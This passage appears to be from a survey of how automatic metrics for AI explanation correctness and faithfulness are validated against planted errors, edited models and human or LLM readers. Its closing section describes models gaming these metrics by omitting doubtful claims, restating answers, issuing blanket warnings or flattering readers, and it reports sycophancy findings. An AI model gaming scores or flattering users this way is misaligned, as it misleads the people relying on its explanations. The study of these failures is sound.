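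The half points make these scores harder to interpret. GPT-5 Mini scored 65% in English, but it answered "uncertain" 56% of the time. We can calculate from these figures that it was right in about 84% of the cases where it gave a verdict. Gemini 3 Flash scored 16 points higher overall and was almost never uncertain, but its verdicts were right about 82% of the time. Someone who can send doubtful cases to an expert might prefer GPT-5 Mini.

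### Planted errors and real ones

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) distinguishes three sources of test cases. Models make *natural* errors in ordinary use. *Semi-natural* errors are also the model's own, but researchers provoke them, for instance by withholding a document that the model needs. Researchers plant *synthetic* errors themselves. A checker may do well on planted errors by recognising how the researchers made them, so *Mycelium* treats a score as describing the checker and the test set together.

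A score can perform very differently on planted failures than on a system's own answers. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited their company's system for answering questions from databases, which uses a score to decide whether to show or withhold each answer. In one test, they took correct answers and planted the failures that each of the score's checks was designed to catch. In another, they scored the system's own answers to 1,534 benchmark questions. On those answers, the score separated right from wrong only weakly, and 35.7% of the right ones were withheld.

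Real errors can be harder to detect than planted ones. Venkat and Anjali describe a query that counts the sites in one state and returns 2, when the true number is 213. The query runs correctly and the arithmetic is right, but staff had stopped filling in the location column years earlier.

Plausible errors may also be harder to notice than absurd ones. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model found nine of 12 nonsensical insertions in documents but only six of 12 edits that reversed a statement's meaning. The samples are too small to establish a difference, but the result is a reason to make planted errors believable.

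Results on planted errors may still show which checkers are better. Qiu and colleagues report that, across their 14 models, scores on planted errors correlated strongly with success at detecting natural ones. However, a test that ranks checkers correctly can overstate how many errors they will catch.

Natural errors are often too rare to provide a large test. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 real peer reviews with the papers under review and found only 20 hallucinations. When errors are rare, a larger share of a checker's warnings are also false. Suppose a checker catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound texts. In a test where half the texts contain errors, 95% of its warnings are correct. Among the 1,161 reviews, it would flag 18 of the 20 with hallucinations and about 57 sound ones, so only 24% of its warnings would be correct.

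*To Err Is Human* (2025) combines two methods to test a program that looks for mistakes in research papers. Planted mistakes show how many errors the program finds, and people review its warnings about the original papers to see how many are right. Planted mistakes can't show how many warnings are right, because a warning about anything else in the paper may point to a real mistake that nobody had noticed.

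A planted error may also turn out to be correct. *Delulu* (2026) started with about 40,000 pairs of code samples, each with a correct version and a supposedly wrong one written by an LLM. Nobody had yet run the code, so some of the "wrong" versions may have been valid. If a judge had accepted a valid one, its answer would have been scored as wrong.

Researchers can also plant errors that separate truth from support by a citation, two properties that usually go together. *DREAM* (2026) pairs 15 true claims with 15 false ones and gives every claim a web page that supports it. A metric that only compares claims with their citations should accept both claims in a pair, while a metric for truth should accept only the true one.

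### Two models with the same answer and different reasons

Test cases for faithfulness are harder to make because researchers have to know why a model gave its answer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues partly solved this with forced explanations, but those explanations were for answers the model had rejected. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found a way to change the reason for an answer while keeping the answer the same.

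Suppose we edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another copy to treat her as a lawyer. When we ask whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies answer no. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second, and the reverse holds for "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer". A faithfulness metric that evaluates both explanations for the first copy should therefore score the researcher explanation higher.

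*Diagnosticity* is how often a metric ranks an explanation known to be faithful above one known to be unfaithful. If u is the faithful explanation, v the unfaithful one and F the metric:

diagnosticity = P(F(u) > F(v))

Researchers estimate this probability from many pairs. In Zaman and Srivastava's version, *causal diagnosticity*, the edits determine which explanation is faithful. If e₁ and e₂ are the explanations that match edited models M₁ and M₂:

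causal diagnosticity = pairs where F(e₁, M₁) > F(e₂, M₁) ÷ all pairs

Both scores are for the same model, question and answer, so a metric can't score well just by detecting wrong answers. A metric that chose at random, without ties, would score 0.50.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B using four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several steps. In the counting task, for example, the original model's answer is two when asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. If an edit to the model makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture, the answer is still two, but for a different reason. The researchers supplied the explanations themselves because the models' own explanations often didn't mention the edited facts.

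The table shows each metric's lowest and highest diagnosticity over the eight combinations of task and model. CC-SHAP appears twice because it can score both kinds of explanation.

| Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simulatability | 0.005 | 0.077 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc explanations | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| CC-SHAP, chains of thought | 0.318 | 0.939 |
| Early answering | 0.286 | 0.752 |
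| Filler | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| Added mistakes | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Paraphrase | 0.509 | 0.609 |

No metric significantly beat 0.50 across all tasks and models. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.50 in all eight measurements, but significantly so in only five. Even its best result, 0.609, means that it scored the faithful explanation higher in only about six pairs out of ten. When Zaman and Srivastava tried four of the metrics on Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, diagnosticity rose in some tasks and fell in others as model size increased.

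### Ties count as failures

The formula requires the faithful explanation to score strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. This hardly affects metrics with finely graded scores, but metrics that only give a yes or a no produce many ties. If such a metric gave each explanation a yes or a no at random, with equal probability, the faithful one would score higher in a quarter of the pairs, the unfaithful one would score higher in another quarter, and the remaining half would be ties. The metric's diagnosticity would be 0.25, although 0.50 is supposed to represent guessing.

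The inserted-word test's score of 0.000 therefore doesn't show that it prefers unfaithful explanations. It can fail an explanation only when the inserted word changes the answer, so most pairs probably got the same mark twice. We can correct for this by counting a tie as half a success:

adjusted diagnosticity = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

A metric that tied on every pair would then score 0.50, the same as one that guessed.

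Zaman and Srivastava also compared yes-or-no and graded versions of four metrics and found the graded versions more diagnostic every time. For the filler test on fact-checking, diagnosticity rose from 0.008 to 0.824. A graded score can pick up smaller differences, but without the number of ties we can't tell how much of the rise comes from more accurate scoring. Adjusted for ties, the yes-or-no version could have scored anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.50.

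### Did the edits take hold?

Causal diagnosticity assumes that the edited model uses the new fact. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by stating new facts in the prompt. They checked the edits with *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model. An edited model should assign a lower perplexity to the explanation that matches its edit.

This was true of nearly every fact-checking pair but fewer than half of the analogy pairs. The analogy task changes widely known facts, such as which city is the capital of France, and a model may keep using the original fact. In that case, the explanation labelled unfaithful could be the faithful one, and a good metric would be penalised for scoring it higher.

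Another weakness of the analogy task is that all its faithful explanations follow one sentence pattern ("Paris is a city in France ...") and all its unfaithful ones follow another ("The capital of France is Paris ..."). CC-SHAP scored 0.939 for Gemma's chains of thought and 0.318 for Qwen's, but it could get such scores just by rating one pattern or the other higher. Testing every pair on both edited models would fix this, because each explanation would be faithful once and unfaithful once, and a metric that reacted only to the wording would score 0.50. This works for the fact-checking task but not for the analogies, because Paris is a city in France in both models.

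Even when the edits succeed, separating known cases is weak evidence that a metric measures faithfulness unless the metric also beats simple alternatives. On the fact-checking task, always choosing the explanation with the lower perplexity would have beaten every metric, yet few people would call perplexity a measure of faithfulness. Perplexity probably does well because the faithful explanation repeats a fact that the researchers had just put in the prompt.

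To see whether the results depended on the editing method, Zaman and Srivastava repeated three tasks with MEMIT, which changes the model's weights instead of the prompt. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of fact-checking scores. That figure is misleading because two of the metrics scored almost zero both times. Without them, the correlation among the remaining six scores is −0.37, so the editing method may strongly affect which metric looks best.

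### AUROC and FaithCoT-Bench

Diagnosticity needs pairs of explanations for the same answer. When researchers have a collection of separate explanations labelled faithful or unfaithful, they usually report the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC), the same measure that Steyvers and colleagues used for people's confidence. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful explanation gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one:

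AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Suppose two unfaithful explanations have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three faithful ones have scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Matching each unfaithful explanation with each faithful one gives six pairs. The unfaithful explanation scores higher in four pairs, ties in one and scores lower in one. The tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. An AUROC well below 0.50 means the metric ranks explanations backwards.

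*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains over 1,000 chains of thought for this kind of test. Four models wrote them while answering questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. Two experts in LLM reasoning marked each chain as faithful or unfaithful and recorded the steps responsible. They looked for signs that the model had chosen its answer first and justified it afterwards, and for breaks in the reasoning, such as skipped steps. Shen and colleagues compared eleven detection methods, and LLM judges generally matched the experts' labels best.

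*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) audited the benchmark by comparing several detectors with a rule that calls a chain unfaithful whenever its final answer is wrong. The rule requires an answer key, so nobody could use it in practice, but it shows how well a detector could score without measuring faithfulness.

| Signal | All answers | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
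|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The judge's figures come from 1,303 chains and the others from 633, but the judge's AUROC on the smaller set was nearly the same (0.771).

The rule does well because most unfaithful chains in the full set led to wrong answers: 233 of 340 (69%), compared with 281 of 963 faithful chains (29%). The rule therefore correctly flags 69% of the unfaithful chains and passes 71% of the faithful ones. For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC is the average of these two rates, which is about 0.70 here.

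Only the judge did better than the rule, and some of its success may also come from noticing wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues tested this by analysing right and wrong answers separately, so that the judge could no longer tell chains apart by whether their answers were right. The judge scored 0.830 among right answers and 0.679 among wrong ones. The second score somewhat overstates its performance, because it pools four models, and the judge scored no more than about 0.66 on any single model's chains. None of the purpose-built metrics was detectably better than chance among wrong answers.

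### Why step removal ranks explanations backwards

The step-removal metric deletes one step of the reasoning at a time and measures how far the probability of the answer moves. A chain with T steps gets the score:

step-removal score = (1/T) × sum of |P(answer with the full chain) − P(answer without step i)| over all steps i

A high score is supposed to show that the answer depends on the stated reasoning. The metric's AUROC of 0.349 means that unfaithful chains usually scored higher than faithful ones. Among chains that reached the right answer, faithful ones averaged 0.230 and unfaithful ones 0.405.

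Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which has solved a problem can often work out a missing step again. If someone deletes "1 × 2 = 2" from a chain of reasoning about 3!, the model can still reach 6. If someone deletes a step from a chain written to support an answer the model couldn't have reached by itself, the model may no longer reach that answer. If so, the metric measures how much the answer depends on the text, and that dependence can be strongest when the text is a rationalisation.

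*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) also found AUROCs below chance for metrics that alter the reasoning, according to Angdembay and colleagues. The researchers constructed the cases so that they knew which explanations were faithful, so human labels can't be the only reason for the poor results.

This also shows how agreement with an existing metric can mislead. Angdembay and colleagues found a signal that correlated at 0.87 with the step-removal score but did no better than chance against the human labels.

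### What the annotators could see

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a model's real reasoning, so their experts relied on visible signs of unfaithfulness. The instructions told them to read the question, the reasoning chain and the final answer. The experts did not see the model's internal activity or run experiments on the model.

One example concerns what the word "coma" originally stood for. The model traced it to a Greek word for deep sleep and correctly concluded that it had never stood for anything. The experts marked the chain unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. It is hard to see where the chain does this, and even a chain that did could accurately record muddled reasoning.

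The experts' final agreement was high, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.97 (kappa, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance). But they calculated it after discussing their disagreements and discarding cases they couldn't resolve. The agreement shows that two people came to share a standard, which could still be wrong. An LLM judge reads the same text as the annotators and can rely on the same cues, so its high AUROC may partly measure how well it reproduces their judgments.

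The labels also changed between the release described in the original paper and the later one that Angdembay and colleagues analysed. In the earlier release, only 204 of 389 unfaithful chains (52%) led to wrong answers. With the earlier counts, the wrong-answer rule would have had an AUROC of about 0.64. The benchmark's documentation also swapped the codes for right and wrong answers until its maintainers corrected it in July 2026. Angdembay and colleagues found the error by comparing the codes with the stored answers.

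They also tried to construct cases that didn't depend on annotators. When a model answered a question wrongly, they gave it a hint towards the right answer, and kept the chains that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. The step-removal metric again ranked chains backwards, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.251 for Qwen2.5 7B. But when they asked the same questions again without the hint, Llama solved 59% of them. Some of its answers may therefore have changed by chance rather than because of the hint, and those chains may have been faithful.

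A simpler method was to tell models the right answer and ask them to justify it. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could usually recognise the resulting reasoning chains, but this training didn't help them recognise the chains that experts had marked unfaithful. Training on the hint cases did help for some combinations of model and question. Test cases that are easy to make and detect can therefore be poor substitutes for the ones that matter.

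### A validation procedure

A researcher with a new metric could test it in the following way.

1. Define the property, the intended use and the result that would count as failure. Fix the metric, its thresholds and the analysis before looking at the test cases. Venkat and Anjali did this when they revised their company's score. They recorded the new rule before generating any answers to a second set of questions, and listed every later departure from the plan. The AUROC rose from 0.566 to 0.725, and the share of right answers withheld fell from 49.0% to 8.8%. They also reported that one of the added checks had missed its target.

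2. Score the same explanations several times. The variation should be much smaller than the differences that the metric is supposed to detect.

3. Make matched pairs that differ in one known defect. For factual correctness, change a claim that the answer depends on, and make harmless edits of similar size for comparison. For faithfulness, edit two copies of a model so that they give the same answer for different reasons, and test each explanation on both copies.

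4. Confirm that the defects are real. Experts who don't know which text was altered can check planted errors. To check an edited model, ask it other questions that depend on the new fact, and discard the pair if the answers don't change as they should.

5. Report correct rankings, ties and incorrect rankings separately, and count each tie as half a success. With 400 independent pairs, the standard error is at most 0.025, so a score of 0.56 is distinguishable from chance. With 100 pairs, it isn't.

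6. Run simple rivals on the same cases, including text length, word overlap, perplexity and whether the answer is right. Analyse right and wrong answers separately as well as together.

7. Test natural cases from the setting where people will use the metric. Use at least two ways of labelling them, such as expert judgement and an experiment on the model, and calculate how many warnings would be right at the error rate found there.

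8. Repeat the test on models and subjects that played no part in designing the metric.

Suppose a metric ranks 240 of 400 pairs correctly, ties on 60 and gets 100 wrong. Its adjusted diagnosticity is (240 + 30)/400, or 0.675, which is well above chance. If text length scores 0.66 on the same pairs, the researcher should make new pairs matched for length and repeat the test before claiming the metric measures faithfulness.

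## Do automatic scores predict the effect on human readers?

A metric can detect every planted error and still predict poorly which explanations will help a reader. Anyone who uses an automatic score in place of a human trial relies on its *predictive validity*, the degree to which explanations that score higher also produce better outcomes for people. The relevant outcome depends on the explanation's purpose. For example, it could be whether readers reject more of a model's wrong answers or whether they can solve a new problem a week later.

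*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) advises researchers to check every automatic score against human measures, such as how well people perform with the AI's help or how long they take, and suggests starting with a correlation. This requires researchers to collect many explanations of varying quality for several tasks and score each one automatically. They then assign readers to explanations at random, measure how well the readers do, and compare them with readers who got no explanation.

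The analysis has to separate differences between explanations of the same task from differences between tasks. For example, researchers might score two explanations of a recipe and two of a tax rule, then test readers on each subject.

| Explanation | Automatic score (1–5) | Readers who pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe, version A | 4.6 | 90% |
| Recipe, version B | 4.8 | 88% |
| Tax rule, version A | 3.6 | 52% |
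| Tax rule, version B | 3.8 | 50% |

Across all four explanations, the correlation between score and outcome is 0.97, because recipes are easier to explain and understand than tax. But within each subject, the version with the higher score works slightly worse. A developer who used the score to choose between the two tax explanations would pick the worse one.

Noise causes the opposite problem by hiding a real relationship:

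observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

If the true correlation between an automatic score and a reader outcome is 0.6, and their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.3 respectively, the observed correlation is about 0.29. An outcome based on two or three readers per explanation can easily be that unreliable.

### What the existing comparisons found

Few studies come close to this design. *F1 is Not Enough!* (2020) ranked question-answering systems by automatic scores and by how people performed with them. The usual F1 scores didn't track how often people mistook a wrong answer for a right one, but scores designed for the purpose did. Automatic scores can therefore predict effects on people, at least when comparing systems.

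Other comparisons use people's ratings instead of their performance. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that common metrics correlated only weakly with ratings, that the correlations varied between datasets, and that combining metrics didn't reliably help. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compared three LLM judges with a user study. The highest correlation was 0.498 (p = 0.10). Those two figures imply about 12 data points, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. Two of the judges agreed closely about trustworthiness (0.86), which someone without human data might have mistaken for validation.

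Even readers' own ratings only weakly predict how they perform. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people who were more satisfied with their practice made fewer errors on a later test, but satisfaction accounted for only about 15% of the variation in errors. Satisfaction with the agent that helped them accounted for less than 1%. These correlations also compare people rather than explanations, and someone who finds a task easy may be satisfied and make few errors whichever explanation they read.

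The best result for a cheap rating comes from Arunkumar, who used a program to determine whether acting on an explanation would get a refused request approved. When rating overall quality, GPT-6 Luna ranked an explanation that worked above one that didn't about 94% of the time if it was first asked about that outcome, and 89% of the time if it was asked only about quality. The program only tests what happens when applicants change exactly the facts that the explanation names. No applicant read the explanations, so the result doesn't show whether people would understand or follow them.

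### Highly rated explanations on five tasks

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether highly rated explanations improve decisions. In an earlier study, they collected 660 LLM explanations of energy forecasts, which scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 on G-Eval. For the new experiments, they generated 120 explanations using one of the best set-ups from that study.

LLMs, not people, read these explanations and made all 2,730 judgments. The same models that wrote the explanations, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were prompted to act as readers with a limited background in machine learning and statistics.

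A program forecast a French household's weekly electricity use over 60 weeks. The LLMs turned the SHAP values and other details of each forecast into at most six bullet points. In the table, readers had the same data whether or not they saw the explanations.

| Task | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the experiment with uninformative text | 45.0% | 47.9% |
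| Predict how changed inputs would affect the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error for a new week after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Judge whether a forecast is reliable: ordinary inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Judge whether a forecast is reliable: unusual inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the increases is statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit. In the task with five examples, the explanations could have multiplied the odds of a correct answer by anything from 0.75 to 4.6.

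The first task was also a poor test. The readers had to choose among four ranges of error, and 29 of the 60 forecasts were off by 5% to 15%. Always choosing that range would have scored 48%, slightly more than the LLM readers achieved in any version of the task. Their prompt included an instruction not to default to a "safe" middle answer. The task may be too hard to show whether explanations help, since even readers who had all the data did worse than a constant guess.

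In the first experiment, readers' average confidence rose from 3.33 out of 5 when they saw only the forecast and its inputs to 3.92 when they saw everything, including the explanation. But the SHAP values and the program's typical errors had already raised it to 3.81, and adding the explanation did not increase it significantly (p = 0.62).

To test whether the content of the explanation mattered, Lukassen and colleagues gave some readers an explanation of a different week's forecast. This served as a placebo, since it added text but no information about the forecast in question. Accuracy was 45.8% with the mismatched explanation, close to the results with the real explanation and with none. Confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.90 with the mismatched one and 3.95 with the real one.

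Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence, whatever its content. Their evidence is only suggestive, because the increase with mismatched text narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and the lack of a significant difference between the two texts (p = 0.12) doesn't show that they had the same effect. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, people were about equally satisfied with an agent whether its explanations were useful or uninformative, which provides some support for the conclusion. On two other ratings, the researchers could not establish that the two kinds of explanation were equivalent.

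The explanations had the clearest effect when the inputs were unusual. The researchers made the household's recent consumption implausibly low before winter weeks and implausibly high before summer ones, then reran the forecasting program. The LLMs described the resulting SHAP values as if they made sense. Readers judged 70% of these forecasts reliable when they saw no explanation and 85% when they saw one.

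They also accepted slightly more of the ordinary forecasts. In signal detection terms, the explanations made the LLM readers more accepting (c fell from −1.08 to −1.58) but hardly worse at telling reliable forecasts from unreliable ones (d′ fell from 1.12 to 1.09). Accepting more forecasts is still harmful if someone is relying on the reader to notice a broken meter.

These experiments show that a high rating doesn't guarantee a benefit, at least for LLM readers. They can't show whether an explanation rated 4.8 helps more than one rated 3, because all the explanations came from a highly rated set-up.

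### When can an LLM stand in for a reader?

*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) distinguishes studies of AI behaviour from studies that use AI to learn about people. Only the second kind needs evidence that the AI responds as people do. Lukassen and colleagues' results are direct evidence about AI readers, such as an agent that reads an explanation before acting on a forecast. They also suggest hypotheses to test with human readers. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that explanations would mislead people even more, but say that human studies are needed to check this.

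Evidence from behavioural science is mixed. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison of 156 experiments. LLM participants reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If one model had both rates, its results would be almost worthless as evidence about people, because it would find a significant effect about equally often whether or not the effect was significant in people.

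*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports a more favorable result, that LLMs can recover whether an effect exists and its direction, but not reliably its size. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), LLMs have more difficulty reproducing interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. The result for unusual inputs particularly needs checking with people because it is an interaction, in which explanations raised accuracy slightly on ordinary inputs and halved it on unusual ones.

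Hullman and colleagues describe three ways to use LLM participants. Researchers can show that LLMs match people in one setting and then rely on them in a similar one, but nothing guarantees that the match will carry over. They can use LLMs to decide which experiments to run with people. Or they can combine the two kinds of data statistically, using a sample that both groups have judged. A simple version is:

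estimate for people = LLM average over all explanations + (human average − LLM average over the shared sample)

Suppose LLM readers make the right decision with 72% of 1,000 explanations. People read a random 100 of these and are right 58% of the time, while the LLMs are right 70% of the time on the same 100. The estimate of people's accuracy on all 1,000 is 72 + (58 − 70) = 60%.

This corrects for the LLMs' average error, but it saves money only if their answers predict people's answers well. If the correlation between the two is r, 100 human answers combined with unlimited LLM answers give at most the precision of 100 ÷ (1 − r²) human answers alone. That is 278 answers if r is 0.8, but only 104 if r is 0.2.

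### Checking models against published experiments

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) compared 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, with five published experiments in which people used explanations. They asked whether the models ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people did, even if the averages differed.

A ranking can survive large errors if the errors are similar. If a model scores 20 points higher than people with one type of explanation and 21 points higher with another, it will still rank them correctly when the human averages differ by more than 1 point. In general, the order of types i and j is safe if:

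|errorᵢ − errorⱼ| < |human averageᵢ − human averageⱼ|

The error is the model's average minus the human average. In an experiment that taught people to predict whether drinkers were over a blood alcohol limit, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with neither. The model's errors for the first two types could differ by up to 2.2 points without changing which type scored higher. The models might have known the formula for blood alcohol, so Kenny and colleagues used an invented rule with unnamed variables instead.

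| What people did in the original experiment | Average rank correlation with the 14 models |
|---|---|
| Learned a rule and applied it to new cases | 0.71 |
| Predicted incomes with or without AI advice | 0.67 |
| Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Edited training data to improve a diabetes model | 0.57 |
| Rated their willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal | 0.51 |

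These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The experiments on learning, income and diabetes each ranked only three conditions, so a random order would have a one in six chance of being exactly right and an even chance of giving a positive correlation. In the learning task, eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, compared with the two or three expected by chance, but models with similar training data are likely to succeed or fail together. The film and loan experiments measured people's stated intentions, not their behavior. In the loan task, Kenny and colleagues tested only whether models, like people, preferred plans that required smaller changes.

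The method failed on a second task with AI advice, in which participants matched each short biography to one of five professions. In the original experiment, people did best when they saw similar examples along with the advice. The models were already so accurate without help that explanations could barely improve their answers. Kenny and colleagues reported this task separately and left it out of the averages, so the 0.67 describes only the income task. Researchers can check for this problem in advance by testing the LLM without explanations, then drop the task if the LLM scores close to 100%.

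LLM readers were more likely to reproduce the human order when the human averages differed more (a rank correlation of 0.54 over 26 comparisons). They therefore seem most dependable for large differences, which are also the easiest to detect in a small human trial. Choosing a stronger model doesn't solve this problem, since Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order exactly for learning and income but had a correlation of −0.5 with it for the diabetes model. None of the five experiments tested LLM-written explanations, so it remains unclear whether LLM readers would rank fluent LLM prose as people do.

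### Agreement depends on the question

Studies of simulatability provide a more direct comparison. Chen and colleagues measured how often people and LLMs agreed on the answer an explanation implied. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to news summaries and medical advice in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. They split each explanation into items, such as "include the key event", and checked whether these appeared in the model's response to a new input. The table gives agreement as kappa, with GPT-4 as the LLM for the first two tasks and GPT-4 Turbo for the others.

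| Task | Two people | A person and an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Which of two replies is better | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| News summaries | 0.35 to 0.71 | 0.48 to 0.71 |
| Medical advice | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.74 |

The LLMs agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, though somewhat less on medical advice. Choosing a capable model mattered, since GPT-3's kappa was only 0.34 on StrategyQA and 0.06 on the choice between replies.

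Hong and Roth's LLM judge agreed with their volunteers much less, at 60%, which is a kappa of roughly 0.2 if both answers are equally common. Much of the difference probably comes from the instructions. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a qualification test and a written rule for deciding what an explanation implies, while Hong and Roth's volunteers simply guessed what a "robot" would say.

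An LLM can therefore replace someone who applies a written rule more easily than an ordinary reader can be replaced. Agreement of 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, so adding LLM answers to 100 volunteers' answers would help only about as much as adding four more volunteers.

Good agreement on one step doesn't validate the rest of the procedure. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news explanations into items correctly, but only 57% of the medical ones.

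### Why LLM readers can mislead

LLM readers often know more than the people they replace, and instructions may not change that. Poché and colleagues had LLMs predict how a classifier would label film reviews as positive or negative. The LLMs almost always gave the reviews' true labels, whatever examples or explanations they received. Telling them explicitly to simulate the classifier generally made their predictions worse. Explanations helped more when the LLMs had to distinguish similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, because that task was harder to solve directly. Lukassen and colleagues told an LLM that it knew little about statistics, which may be similarly ineffective.

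Several LLMs don't make a varied group of readers. Three of the models that Poché and colleagues tested made the same prediction about 85% of the time. Repeated runs of one model also vary, but that variation doesn't reproduce the differences in expertise and attention among people.

Showing a model's reasoning can also affect LLMs and people differently. In Tu and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer answers when it saw the reasoning behind them, while people in Palod and colleagues' experiment accepted more. The studies used different questions and different models' reasoning, so they don't show what caused the difference, but a developer who had tested only Claude would have expected the wrong effect on people.

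Finally, an LLM doesn't get tired or skip paragraphs. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers consider this an advantage because it allows longer questionnaires. In a test of explanations, however, it hides a drawback of long texts, which is that people may not read all of them. An explanation with its main warning in the last sentence may work for an LLM and fail for someone who stops after two sentences. In Kim and colleagues' study, for instance, most participants never opened any of the sources.

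### Combining automatic screening with human trials

Testing every version of an explanation on people is usually too expensive. Suppose readers make the right decision 60% of the time, and a new prompt for writing explanations might raise this to 65%. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would need about 1,470 independent decisions in each group. Comparing 20 prompts would take almost 30,000 decisions.

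Automatic checks can reduce those 20 prompts to two or three. They are most useful for rejecting explanations with a definite fault, such as one that reverses the direction of a SHAP value. LLM readers can then help find unclear instructions and tasks that are too easy, and roughly rank very different types of explanation.

Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with about 100 LLM responses per condition. With that many, a model reproduced 93% of the comparisons in its own full-sample ranking. Adding more responses makes the model's ranking more stable but no closer to the human ranking.

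The human trial should compare the remaining versions against both no explanation and a mismatched one. It should also include enough unusual inputs to show whether explanations make people overlook a failure. Automatic screening may be enough for a developer's debugging aid, where mistakes do little harm and are soon noticed, but not for explanations that doctors or loan applicants will act on.

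The trial should also include a random sample of the explanations that screening rejected. If those help readers as much as the accepted ones do, the score isn't selecting useful explanations. Researchers couldn't discover this by testing only the accepted ones.

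## What happens when models are trained to score well on an explanation metric?

A developer who uses an automatic score to choose among 20 prompts can only pick from explanations that the LLM already writes. Training changes the LLM itself, over thousands of examples, towards whatever raises the score. If the score is a proxy for explanation quality, training also reinforces habits that raise the score without improving the explanations.

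This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. If people who write clearly also tend to check their facts, clarity is a fair proxy for truth. But an LLM can learn to write clearly without checking anything, and then the clarity of its explanations is only weak evidence that they are true.

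### Four cheap ways to raise a score

Claim precision, the share of claims that a source supports, rises when an explanation leaves out anything doubtful. Deleting the one false claim from the account of the Challenger disaster raises its score from 87.5% to 100%, but the account no longer gives a cause.

An explanation can raise simulatability without giving any reason for the answer, by restating the answer and adding a general rule. Suppose a model refuses a loan and also refuses it in 80% of the changed questions, and an observer without an explanation correctly predicts 70% of the model's answers. The explanation "I refused this loan, and I would refuse nearly any similar one" could lead the observer to predict a refusal every time and be right 80% of the time. The NSG would then be 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 0.33, close to the 0.35 that GPT-5.2's explanations achieved in the study by Mayne and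 colleagues.

False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, falls when an explanation makes readers doubt every answer. Maria, the reader in the earlier example, had a false trust of 14%. If constant warnings led her to accept only 32 of the 80 right answers and 2 of the 20 wrong ones, her false trust would fall to 6%. Her d′ would still be 1.03, so she would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. She would also make only 50 correct decisions instead of 80.

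Readers rate an explanation higher when it flatters them, for instance by beginning "As you rightly suspected". According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that most evidence linking flattery to training on human feedback is observational and doesn't cleanly separate the possible causes.

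### Training on human approval

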